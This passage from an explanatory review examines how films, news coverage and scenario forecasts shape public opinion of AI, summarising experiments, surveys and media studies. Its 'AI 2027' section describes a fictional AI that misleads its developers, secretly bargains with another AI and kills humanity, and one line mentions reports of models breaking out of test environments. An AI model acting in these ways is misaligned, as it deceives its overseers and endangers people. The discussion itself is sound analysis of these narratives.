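The most careful experiment with a whole film is in *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, who randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory who befriends the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who meet a man building a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

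Afterwards, those who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a service robot could do for elderly people. The difference was 1.00 points on a five-point scale, more than one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. But their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher, and with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

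Appel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the film encouraged acceptance indirectly. In their analysis, the film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity was associated with a score 0.38 points higher on a scale of how well such robots fitted a person's idea of themselves, and each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30.

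Only the first of those links was tested by random assignment. The other two are correlations among the students, and someone who already liked robots might score highly on all the scales. The indirect effect of 0.30 is larger than the overall effect of 0.16, so the film's other effects in the model must have been negative on balance. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a robot better can also put people off it.

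Appel and colleagues tested the students again about 16 days later, which most researchers in this field don't do. The difference in clarity was still 0.97 points, so at least this effect was not a passing mood. This is good evidence that a film can teach people what a machine is for, but weaker evidence about fear, because the robot in *Robot and Frank* is helpful. They acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology might have had a different result.

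Researchers have tested the effects of books much less. In the closest example, an earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. This gives some support to the view that fiction makes technology attractive, but a short story is very different from a novel like *Player Piano*.

### Killer robots and frightening pictures

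Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting films to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, published in 2018. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked half the sample first about the science-fiction films and series they had seen, and then about the weapons. The other half got these questions in the reverse order, so only the first group had films freshly in mind when asked about the weapons.

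They reported on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, that neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier post on the same survey, Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening, not because of the name. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words.

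However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they were asked about films first. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening franchises such as *The Terminator* were more likely to be opposed than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. Young and Carpenter could randomize the order of the questions but not what people had watched, so the link between viewing and opposition may have other causes. The result is consistent with the idea that a reminder of a film affects only people to whom the film already means a great deal.

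Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the separate effects of pictures and text on support for AI among 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could "spell the end of humanity", some both claims and some neither. Each person also saw popular virtual assistants, friendly household robots, menacing AIs from *The Terminator* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, or no picture. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

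The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but the sentences had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the sentences had no effect. Neither sentence made a significant difference compared with reading no claim, and people who read both ended up close to those who read neither.

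Pictures and words had a larger effect when they matched. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, which would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. But chance is less likely to explain the whole gap, because these are the two combinations one would have expected to score highest and lowest. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with AI needed a sentence to know what to conclude from a picture.

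*The Terminator* may still have influenced what people believe about AI, despite this experiment's result. Most of the people who were not shown a picture of a Terminator in March 2020 had already seen one many times. The experiment measured the effect of one more picture, whereas cultivation is the cumulative effect of repeated exposure. To measure that directly, researchers would need a comparison group that had grown up without these films and the jokes about them, and such people are hard to find in the United States.

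### News reports and warnings

News items about human extinction have had larger effects, at least in the first few minutes. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each, which the Existential Risk Observatory ran in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed likely causes of extinction, read an article or watched a video about the risk from AI, and then answered the same questions again. The Observatory counted a person's awareness as higher if they moved AI up their list or added it. Between 26 and 64 percent of participants did so, depending on the article or video, and the average was 40 percent.

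That measure can overstate the effect, because people who change their answers at random can raise the figure but can't lower it. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction within a century is a fairer measure, because random rises and falls cancel out. This estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had more effect than articles. But every participant saw a warning, so the study can't separate the warning's effect from that of being asked the same question twice by people who obviously expect a different answer. The Observatory did not test how long the change lasted, though it cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist.

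A public lecture had a similar effect on people who started with a very different opinion. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

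The averages don't show how differently newcomers and experts responded. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The experts may have already taken the arguments into account, but ten people are too few to be sure. The audience had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, one of the researchers gave it, and Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. Even so, 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer after an hour of discussion.

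Critics of warnings about existential risk from AI worry that they distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read apocalyptic headlines remained concerned about present harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich, where she works, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of discussing present ones.

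A change of opinion does not always lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They think that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, because these raise more concern. Polling in 2026 fits this argument, since few voters who thought extinction likely chose AI as a top issue. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fear and a credible message made people see more risk, but convincing them that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for their support of it.

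### What surveys of viewers can show

Unlike experiments, surveys can cover years of viewing. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 where they got their information about AI and what they thought AI could do. People who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to think it could replace human jobs, but so were people who named the news.

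It mattered more whether people thought films, series and games portray AI realistically. The table gives shares calculated from Nader and colleagues' published counts. The last two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer.

| | Think entertainment portrays AI realistically | Think it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
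| AI could be used to watch people | 45% | 59% |
| Could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

People who believed fiction about AI were more optimistic than others, and less likely to expect AI to take jobs or watch people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fiction mainly frightened people. The two groups also differed slightly on whether AI would take over the world, but chance could easily explain that. One reason for the optimism may be that people had different stories in mind. More than half of respondents thought the AI in *Her* was realistic, but only about a third thought so of *The Terminator*.

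Another survey, of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, supports the view that fiction makes technology attractive. The researchers asked about mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer, as happens to Will Caster in *Transcendence*. The more often people watched science fiction, the more they supported developing the technology. People who watched nearly every day scored about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale than those who rarely watched, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. However, frequent viewers were not clearly more likely to think that anyone would succeed.

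The same survey is one of the few to test narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, on this subject. Absorption in science fiction explained nearly all of the link between watching it and supporting technology to make other planets habitable, but it did not explain support for mind uploading. Following science news predicted support for both technologies more strongly than watching science fiction did.

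People can also be both attracted to AI and afraid of it. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but more likely to believe that the generators would take jobs. A survey that measures only support or only expected job losses will make science fiction's link to public opinion look more one-sided than it is.

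#### Why a correlation is not an effect

None of these surveys can show that watching science fiction changed anyone's mind, because people choose what to watch. Suppose that 100 people love new technology and 100 do not. Sixty of the enthusiasts watch science fiction, and 60 percent of enthusiasts support mind uploading, whether they watch or not. Twenty of the others watch, and 20 percent of that group support mind uploading, whether they watch or not. Half of all viewers (40 of 80) then support it, compared with a third of non-viewers (40 of 120). That is a gap of 17 percentage points, even though watching had no effect on anyone's views.

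Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. The mind-uploading survey included age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and total viewing, but its only measure of enthusiasm for technology was how closely people followed news about it. Adjustment also can't show whether the viewing or the belief came first. People who already fear robots may avoid films about robots or seek them out.

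Surveying the same people twice helps show whether their media habits or their attitudes came first. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed Americans twice during 2020 for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). People who followed technology news tended to become more supportive of AI. Watching science fiction did not predict a change by itself. According to Pintér, science fiction viewers who also followed technology news became more favourable, while those who often talked about technology with other people became less so. Something else may have caused both the habits and the changes in attitude, but the results count against any simple rule that science fiction makes people afraid of AI. They also resemble the results of Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, in which a picture had an effect only when the words beside it supported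 the same view.

### The imagination gap

Most of these studies measured support or fear, but Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked at what people are able to imagine. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, who were not studying science or technology and didn't work in computing. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the students said they liked science fiction.

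The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad future involving robots and AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. This distinguishes the futures people can imagine from the ones they expect, which polls usually don't do. A person might describe a war against robots in great detail without thinking it will happen, and a pollster would be wrong to count that description as a fear.

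The students found bad futures easy to describe. They talked about cities in flames, machine dictatorships and survivors living in small groups. About a third of them used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. When asked to describe a very negative future, one woman answered, "Like the Matrix!" Some described machines making people obsolete rather than rebelling against them. One imagined people who are no longer useful sitting at home all day, as in *WALL-E*.

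Their good futures were much vaguer. One student hoped that health care and education would be "much better" and every country safer. Most others described conveniences, such as robots that wash the dishes or a house that obeys spoken commands. Only a few students cited fiction as a positive example, and they named *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which depicts a society that has solved its problems. Vicsek and Pinter call this asymmetry the AI futures imagination gap.

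The bad futures were a century or two away and involved the collapse or complete reorganisation of society, while the good ones were close to the present, with better appliances and much the same society. A few students noticed the lack of positive utopias. One said that without them to strive for, people keep adapting to whatever technology comes next instead of developing the technology they want.

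More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to describe, often because they had seen so many versions of it. Some said the good future was easier, but Vicsek and Pinter suspect wishful thinking in some of these answers. One man said a positive future was easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen.

#### Imagining is not expecting

Most students did not believe the stories they used. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Nearly everyone else thought it contained some truth that film-makers had exaggerated for drama. Students usually thought the worst futures were unlikely and 100 to 200 years away. They were more inclined to expect moderately good futures, in which robots help around the house. The futures they pictured most vividly were therefore ones they thought unlikely, which is close to what Hughes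 and Kitzinger found in Britain.

A few students reacted against the films and became more positive about AI because the stories seemed unfairly negative. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect and warn that it may lead people to dismiss a real problem because it sounds like the plot of a film.

Students were not very good judges of their own influences. Eight of the 60 said science fiction had not affected them, but seven of those eight had brought it up without prompting, as had 50 of the 60 overall. Many had picked up the stories from jokes and conversations. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one man said. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said science fiction had influenced their view of AI, though only 16 called the influence extreme. These self-reports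 may be unreliable for the same reason. Santos and colleagues also recruited partly through online forums for science-fiction fans.

The interviews are good evidence that these students had an imagination gap, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused it. Disasters may be easier to describe whatever people have watched, because a disaster can be a single event, such as a city burning, while a good society needs many things to go right at once. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about a subject with fewer famous films, such as the future of farming, and seeing whether the gap is smaller. The sample was also small, young, educated and from one city, though none of the students mentioned specifically Hungarian science fiction.

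Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically, because people who can picture only what they want to avoid will have trouble debating what they want. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to find steps that could lead there. In one such exercise, AI experts produced a fairly detailed vision of AI that serves human well-being, nature and justice. But unlike a student in an interview, they had expertise, a session devoted to the task and a trained facilitator, so this doesn't show how much the method would help the public.

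### What changed when people could use AI themselves

Much of this evidence comes from a time when few people had knowingly talked to a capable AI. Young and Carpenter collected their data in 2013 and Liang and Lee in 2015. The surveys by Nader and colleagues, Bingaman and colleagues, and Brewer's 2020 team date from the first year of the pandemic, and Appel and colleagues' film experiment is older still. The Observatory tested news items just as ChatGPT was becoming known.

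Vicsek and Pinter's study is especially useful because they asked the same questions in two sets of interviews. In the first, several students said that the only AI they had used was a basic assistant such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. Students often relied mainly on science fiction when thinking about the future. By the second set, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and relied more on their own experience. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions, and were more likely to say that films no longer shaped their expectations much.

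After experience with chatbots, some students thought the films looked exaggerated, while others thought that if a machine could already converse this fluently, the films might have been partly right. Opinions about AI's creativity changed more clearly. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that AI would not produce genuine art in the foreseeable future, if ever. By the second set of interviews, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

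The two sets of interviews were with different people, so some of the change may reflect who took part. News coverage of AI also changed, so chatbots may not be the only cause. But the shift makes sense, since people who use AI for their coursework have less need to learn what it is like from films. Using AI did less to close the imagination gap. Students in the second group drew on their experience with AI when they described good futures, but they mostly imagined more of what they already had, and many still found it hard to picture anything better.

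## How do journalists, forecasters and politicians use these stories?

Journalists cover AI as a business much more often than as a threat, and most of the coverage that researchers have measured is neutral or favourable. The share of coverage that is alarming has grown since ChatGPT appeared, and the total volume has grown far more. Some forecasters now write their predictions as stories, and politicians mention films when they explain what worries them about AI. A story only occasionally seems to have changed what anyone in power did.

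### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They paid online workers to rate over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and three workers rated each one. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period.

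The share of AI articles that mention a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled, but it was very small to begin with. The workers who labeled the articles found only 231 mentions in thirty years. That count is generous, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if any one of three workers chose it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

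Fast and Horvitz also looked at which subject keywords appeared with articles about AI. "Science fiction" had its strongest link with AI in the early 1990s, when the field was in a slump. Chess replaced it later that decade, followed by search engines and then driverless cars. So the newspaper relied less on fiction as it got more real products to write about, much as the Budapest students did once they had used ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz still used Skynet and *Ex Machina* to explain their category "loss of control".

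### Who sets the agenda?

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet published in December 2018 by Brennen, Nielsen and their colleagues, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. The sample was 760 articles, according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reported that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, which ranged from running shoes to brain preservation. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, who was selling AI and also warning about it.

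Favourable coverage can mislead people as badly as frightening coverage. The same researchers thought British journalists were encouraging readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve almost any problem. Reporters rarely asked whether AI was the best answer to a given problem. Readers of those articles might well have come to believe in something like superintelligence without seeing any stories about killer robots.

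Computer scientists often complain that the press is obsessed with killer robots. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen compared that complaint with the research and found little support for it. He cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. However, most of that research is older than ChatGPT.

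### After ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the six months after. A program labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it.

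That is a modest rise, and the measure is broad, since words such as "problem" and "safe" can trigger it. But the sites also published far more about AI after the launch, with the sample growing from 132 articles a month to 842. At those rates, about 50 articles a month contained some language of danger before the launch and about 377 did after it. Such articles were still a minority, but a regular reader of these sites would have seen seven or eight times as many of them. This may be why so many people think of AI coverage as alarming.

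The tone within those articles changed more than their share did. Two people independently read 400 of the sentences about danger. Before the launch, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and in the others it was often neutral or was helping against some other threat. Afterwards it was the source in about two-thirds. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Sentences that presented AI as a threat without explaining what it might do also roughly doubled, to nearly 30 percent.

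Headlines followed a similar pattern. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States over the same twelve months. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, but negative sentiment rose by 59 percent and positive sentiment fell by 26 percent. They also built an index of "AI anxiety" from features such as questions, talk of the future, and AI as the subject of a human verb. It rose by 61 percent in the five regional papers and fell by 7 percent in the five national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that papers which had hardly covered AI before were less prepared to cover it calmly. (The paper with the least anxious headlines was also regional, *La Voz de Galicia*, which had been writing about local uses of AI for some time.)

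*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers the largest and most positive of these collections, with 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023. A sentiment program rated 66 percent of them neutral and 28 percent positive, leaving about 6 percent negative. However, 3,076 of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. Even if all of those were rated positive, removing them would leave 18 percent of the remaining articles positive and 7 percent negative. The program's reliability is a bigger problem, because it was trained on social media posts and rated only 74 percent of such posts correctly.

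#### Which harms do journalists report?

News articles about AI's harms are mostly about ordinary harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to list 47,731 negative effects of AI reported in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 31 percent were risks to society, and 3.45 percent were existential risks. In Sweden, most of the articles examined for *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) made no core argument about risk. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones.

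Averages like these hide differences between outlets. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked at 12,385 articles that reported harm in six countries. Among American outlets, those on the right wrote most about deliberate misuse. It featured in 43 percent of their articles and often meant a government or company making AI "woke". Left-leaning outlets also reported misuse, but worried about far-right content. On the safety of AI systems themselves, left-leaning outlets tended to describe unreliable products with weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones were more likely to bring up extinction or loss of control.

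By September 2026, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to worry that AI would end humanity. The slant of earlier coverage might have suggested the opposite, so it does not explain the split in any simple way.

None of these studies counts references to science fiction made since ChatGPT's release. Sanguinetti and Palomo came closest. They had a language model check each headline for two of the fears that Cave and Dihal identified, AI escaping human control and AI making people obsolete. But they combined the answers with those for other dangers, so their published index doesn't show which storyline journalists prefer.

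The belief that news about AI is mostly alarming was therefore wrong for the period researchers have studied, which ends in October 2024. Coverage in 2026 may well be darker, since it includes reports of models breaking out of test environments and researchers resigning in public.

### The trouble with Terminator pictures

Critics who complain about killer robots in the media are partly complaining about the pictures. An editor illustrating a story about a hiring algorithm has nothing obvious to photograph, and a metal skull with red eyes is instantly recognisable. Nielsen acknowledges that some articles use stills of the T-600 robot from the *Terminator* films. Critics usually give examples rather than a count, so it is hard to say how common such pictures are.

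Researchers also object to friendlier stock images, such as white plastic robots, glowing blue brains, and a robot's finger reaching towards a human one in imitation of Michelangelo. These images all make software look like a person or a spirit, and they leave out the people who build it, label its data or live with its decisions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which combines millions of news articles and social media posts with 57 interviews, describes a continuing debate over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind. A photograph of a robot deep in thought suggests a mind before the reader has started the article.

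In 2021 the non-profit We and AI, the BBC's research department and academics at Cambridge helped launch Better Images of AI. The project commissions pictures and releases them free under open licences, which helps because newsrooms often choose whatever is cheap and quick to find. Its library includes pictures of data centres, people working on data, and everyday scenes divided up as an image-recognition program would divide them.

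The best reason to use such pictures is that they are accurate. The case that they would make people less afraid is weaker, because pictures of film villains had no clear effect by themselves in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment. But newspapers would normally print a villain's picture beside a frightening sentence, and that combination did worst. The project also has a practical difficulty, because a picture that represents machine learning correctly may mean nothing to someone who does not already understand the subject.

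### "AI 2027"

A scenario forecast is a prediction written as a dated story of events and presented as non-fiction. Military planners and oil companies have used scenarios for decades, usually several at once so that nobody treats any one of them as certain. The two best-known AI scenarios of recent years each reached a mass audience with one main storyline.

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027" in April 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tested the plot in about 25 role-playing exercises, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. Early in 2027 China steals one of its models, and after that both China and the United States think slowing down is too risky. Copies of the next model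 do most of the programming. Their successor, Agent-4, does the research better than any person, but it has its own goals. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that it has been misleading them, someone leaks a memo to the press, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it.

Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government and strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. In the other ending, the committee isolates Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology ever made.

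The first ending avoids most of the weaknesses of the Hollywood revolt. Agent-4 does not hate anyone, it waits until machines can run the economy without human help, and there is no long war. The ending also includes part of the obsolescence story, since people willingly hand over their power during the years when everything is going well.

Hundreds of thousands of people visited the website, and a video version later drew millions of views. US Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Almost exactly the same reasoning leads to disaster in the scenario. The administration's AI plan that July was largely about building faster. Vance had taken the story seriously, but there is no sign that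 it changed the policy, and it may have confirmed what he already thought about China.

The more technical of two main objections to the forecast came from a physicist who blogs as titotal. Part of the forecast extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in one version of the model each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. This is the feedback schedule from the beginning of this account with *r* = 0.9, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling took six months, AI could do tasks of any length within five years, whether it started with tasks of one second or one week. The early date depended heavily on that assumption. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and revised their model, and by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's central estimate had moved to around 2030, from 2028 when the scenario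 came out. The forecasters had set the story in 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but their central estimates were somewhat later because they also allowed for much later dates.

The political objection is that such stories draw attention away from companies that are gaining power now. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes this case against "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. The distinction is useful, but a story about speculative risks doesn't necessarily make people forget observable ones. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in their experiments, and the better ending of "AI 2027" is itself a warning about concentrated power.

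Trippenbach and colleagues, who want tighter regulation of AI, were disappointed for another reason. They thought the scenario had briefly won media attention without engaging the public, to whom its exponential growth felt unrealistic. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, those about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children's safety performed best.

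### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

In February 2026 Citrini Research, which publishes a popular investment newsletter, released "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story about jobs by its founder, James van Geelen, and the investor Alap Shah. The introduction calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The story is written as a memo from June 2028, in which American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the stock market has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

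In Citrini's scenario, the trouble begins because AI works well. Companies replace office workers with AI agents, see profits rise, and spend the savings on more AI. Customers use agents too, and the agents compare every price and cancel every unused subscription, which ruins businesses that relied on people being too busy to shop around. Well-paid workers who lose their jobs spend less, so firms that sell to them cut costs by buying more AI, and more people lose their jobs. Loans to software companies go bad first, and then investors begin to doubt the mortgages of people who had excellent credit when they borrowed. Output still looks healthy in the national accounts, but little of it reaches households, and Citrini calls this "ghost GDP".

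The post was published on a Sunday and reached millions of people on social media. On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell by about 1.7 percent. American Express and the food-delivery company DoorDash, which the post had described as victims, each fell by around 7 percent. Reporters quickly attributed much of the day's losses to the post. That is plausible for those two shares, since the post named them and gave investors a reason to sell. It is less convincing for the whole market, because President Trump had announced a new global tariff over the weekend and investors had been selling software shares for weeks. IBM fell by 13 percent, but Anthropic had announced that day that its AI could help to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that keeps many of IBM's customers loyal.

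Pierre Yared, the acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed the memo as science fiction. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a longer reply, pointing out that job advertisements for software engineers were rising and that new technologies normally spread slowly at first. The firm also argued that a rush to automate would make computing so expensive that people would be cheaper for many tasks, which is close to Noah Smith's argument about comparative advantage.

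The central dispute is over Citrini's claim that the spiral has no natural brake. Suppose, using invented figures, that households cut spending by 80 cents for every dollar of pay they lose, and firms cut payroll by 50 cents for every dollar of sales they lose. A first round of layoffs worth $100 billion then leads to a second worth $40 billion, a third worth $16 billion and so on. The total is $100 billion/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or about $167 billion, which would mean a bad recession but not an endless one. If households responded the same way, the rounds would stop shrinking only if firms cut at least $1.25 of pay for every dollar of lost sales. Cheap AI could push firms in that direction by making each layoff easier than the last, but the spiral would continue only if firms kept cutting at that rate and governments and central banks did nothing effective.

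"Ghost GDP" has a related problem. In the national accounts, everything firms produce is also somebody's income, so money that no longer goes to workers must go to company owners, suppliers or the state. The economy shrinks only if those recipients neither spend nor invest it. Citrini's partial answer is that rich owners spend a smaller share of their income than office workers do. But a boom in data centres is investment, and while it lasts it supports the economy that the memo describes as collapsing.

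The story of economic displacement moved share prices within a day, while the story of extinction did not. An investor who believes Citrini's memo can sell shares in American Express, but one who believes the darker ending of "AI 2027" has no comparable trade, because nobody would survive to collect the profit. The fall in prices therefore shows that the memo was easy to act on, but it is little evidence of which story people found more credible.

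### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas in March 2026. In the film, Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews people who expect extinction, then enthusiasts who expect an end to disease and poverty, and eventually the heads of several leading AI companies, including Altman and Amodei. He ends up both frightened and hopeful, as the invented word in the title suggests.

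Roher arranges his film as a story that moves from despair to relief, although it has no killer robot and its subjects speak for themselves. Several reviewers thought he was too easy on the executives. The criticism is fair, because the film gives them so much room to describe the risks of their own products as if those risks were outside their control.

Documentaries have sometimes changed what companies or governments do. Trippenbach and colleagues list *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), about climate change, and *Blackfish* (2013), about captive killer whales, among films that mobilised the public. Viewers who disliked what they saw in *Blackfish* could stop buying tickets to SeaWorld, which later stopped breeding killer whales. Roher's viewers have no equally simple way to respond, and many of them use AI products every day.

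### Reagan and *WarGames*

The best example of a film changing policy is *WarGames*, which President Ronald Reagan watched at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. At a White House meeting the following week, he described the plot to advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

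Fifteen months later, in September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers and telecommunications. Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power over civilian systems and restricted that role in 1987. A House committee had also watched a clip from *WarGames*, at a 1983 hearing on computer crime, and Congress passed the first federal law against hacking the next year.

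Reagan's question started the review, so the film influenced its timing, but it had much less influence on the content. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers, and the film's writers consulted him on the script. Specialists therefore knew about the danger, and the film brought it to the attention of a president who had not heard of it. Officials already had the expertise to check whether the film was right. Their directive addressed the realistic half of the plot, in which someone breaks in over a telephone line, but not the half in which a computer decides to start a war.

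### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in the summer of 2023. In its opening scenes, an AI called the Entity tricks a Russian submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he would have found plenty more to worry about after seeing the film.

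Many headlines turned this into a claim that Tom Cruise had inspired the order, but Reed said that Biden was already worried. The White House had been negotiating safety commitments with AI companies before the film opened on 12 July, and seven companies agreed to them nine days later. Biden's staff had also shown him fake pictures of himself and demonstrated how AI could clone a voice. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it dealt with discrimination, fraud and biological weapons, which have little to do with the Entity. The film may have strengthened Biden's interest, but he would almost certainly have issued the order without it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

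### Terminators in the Pentagon and Congress

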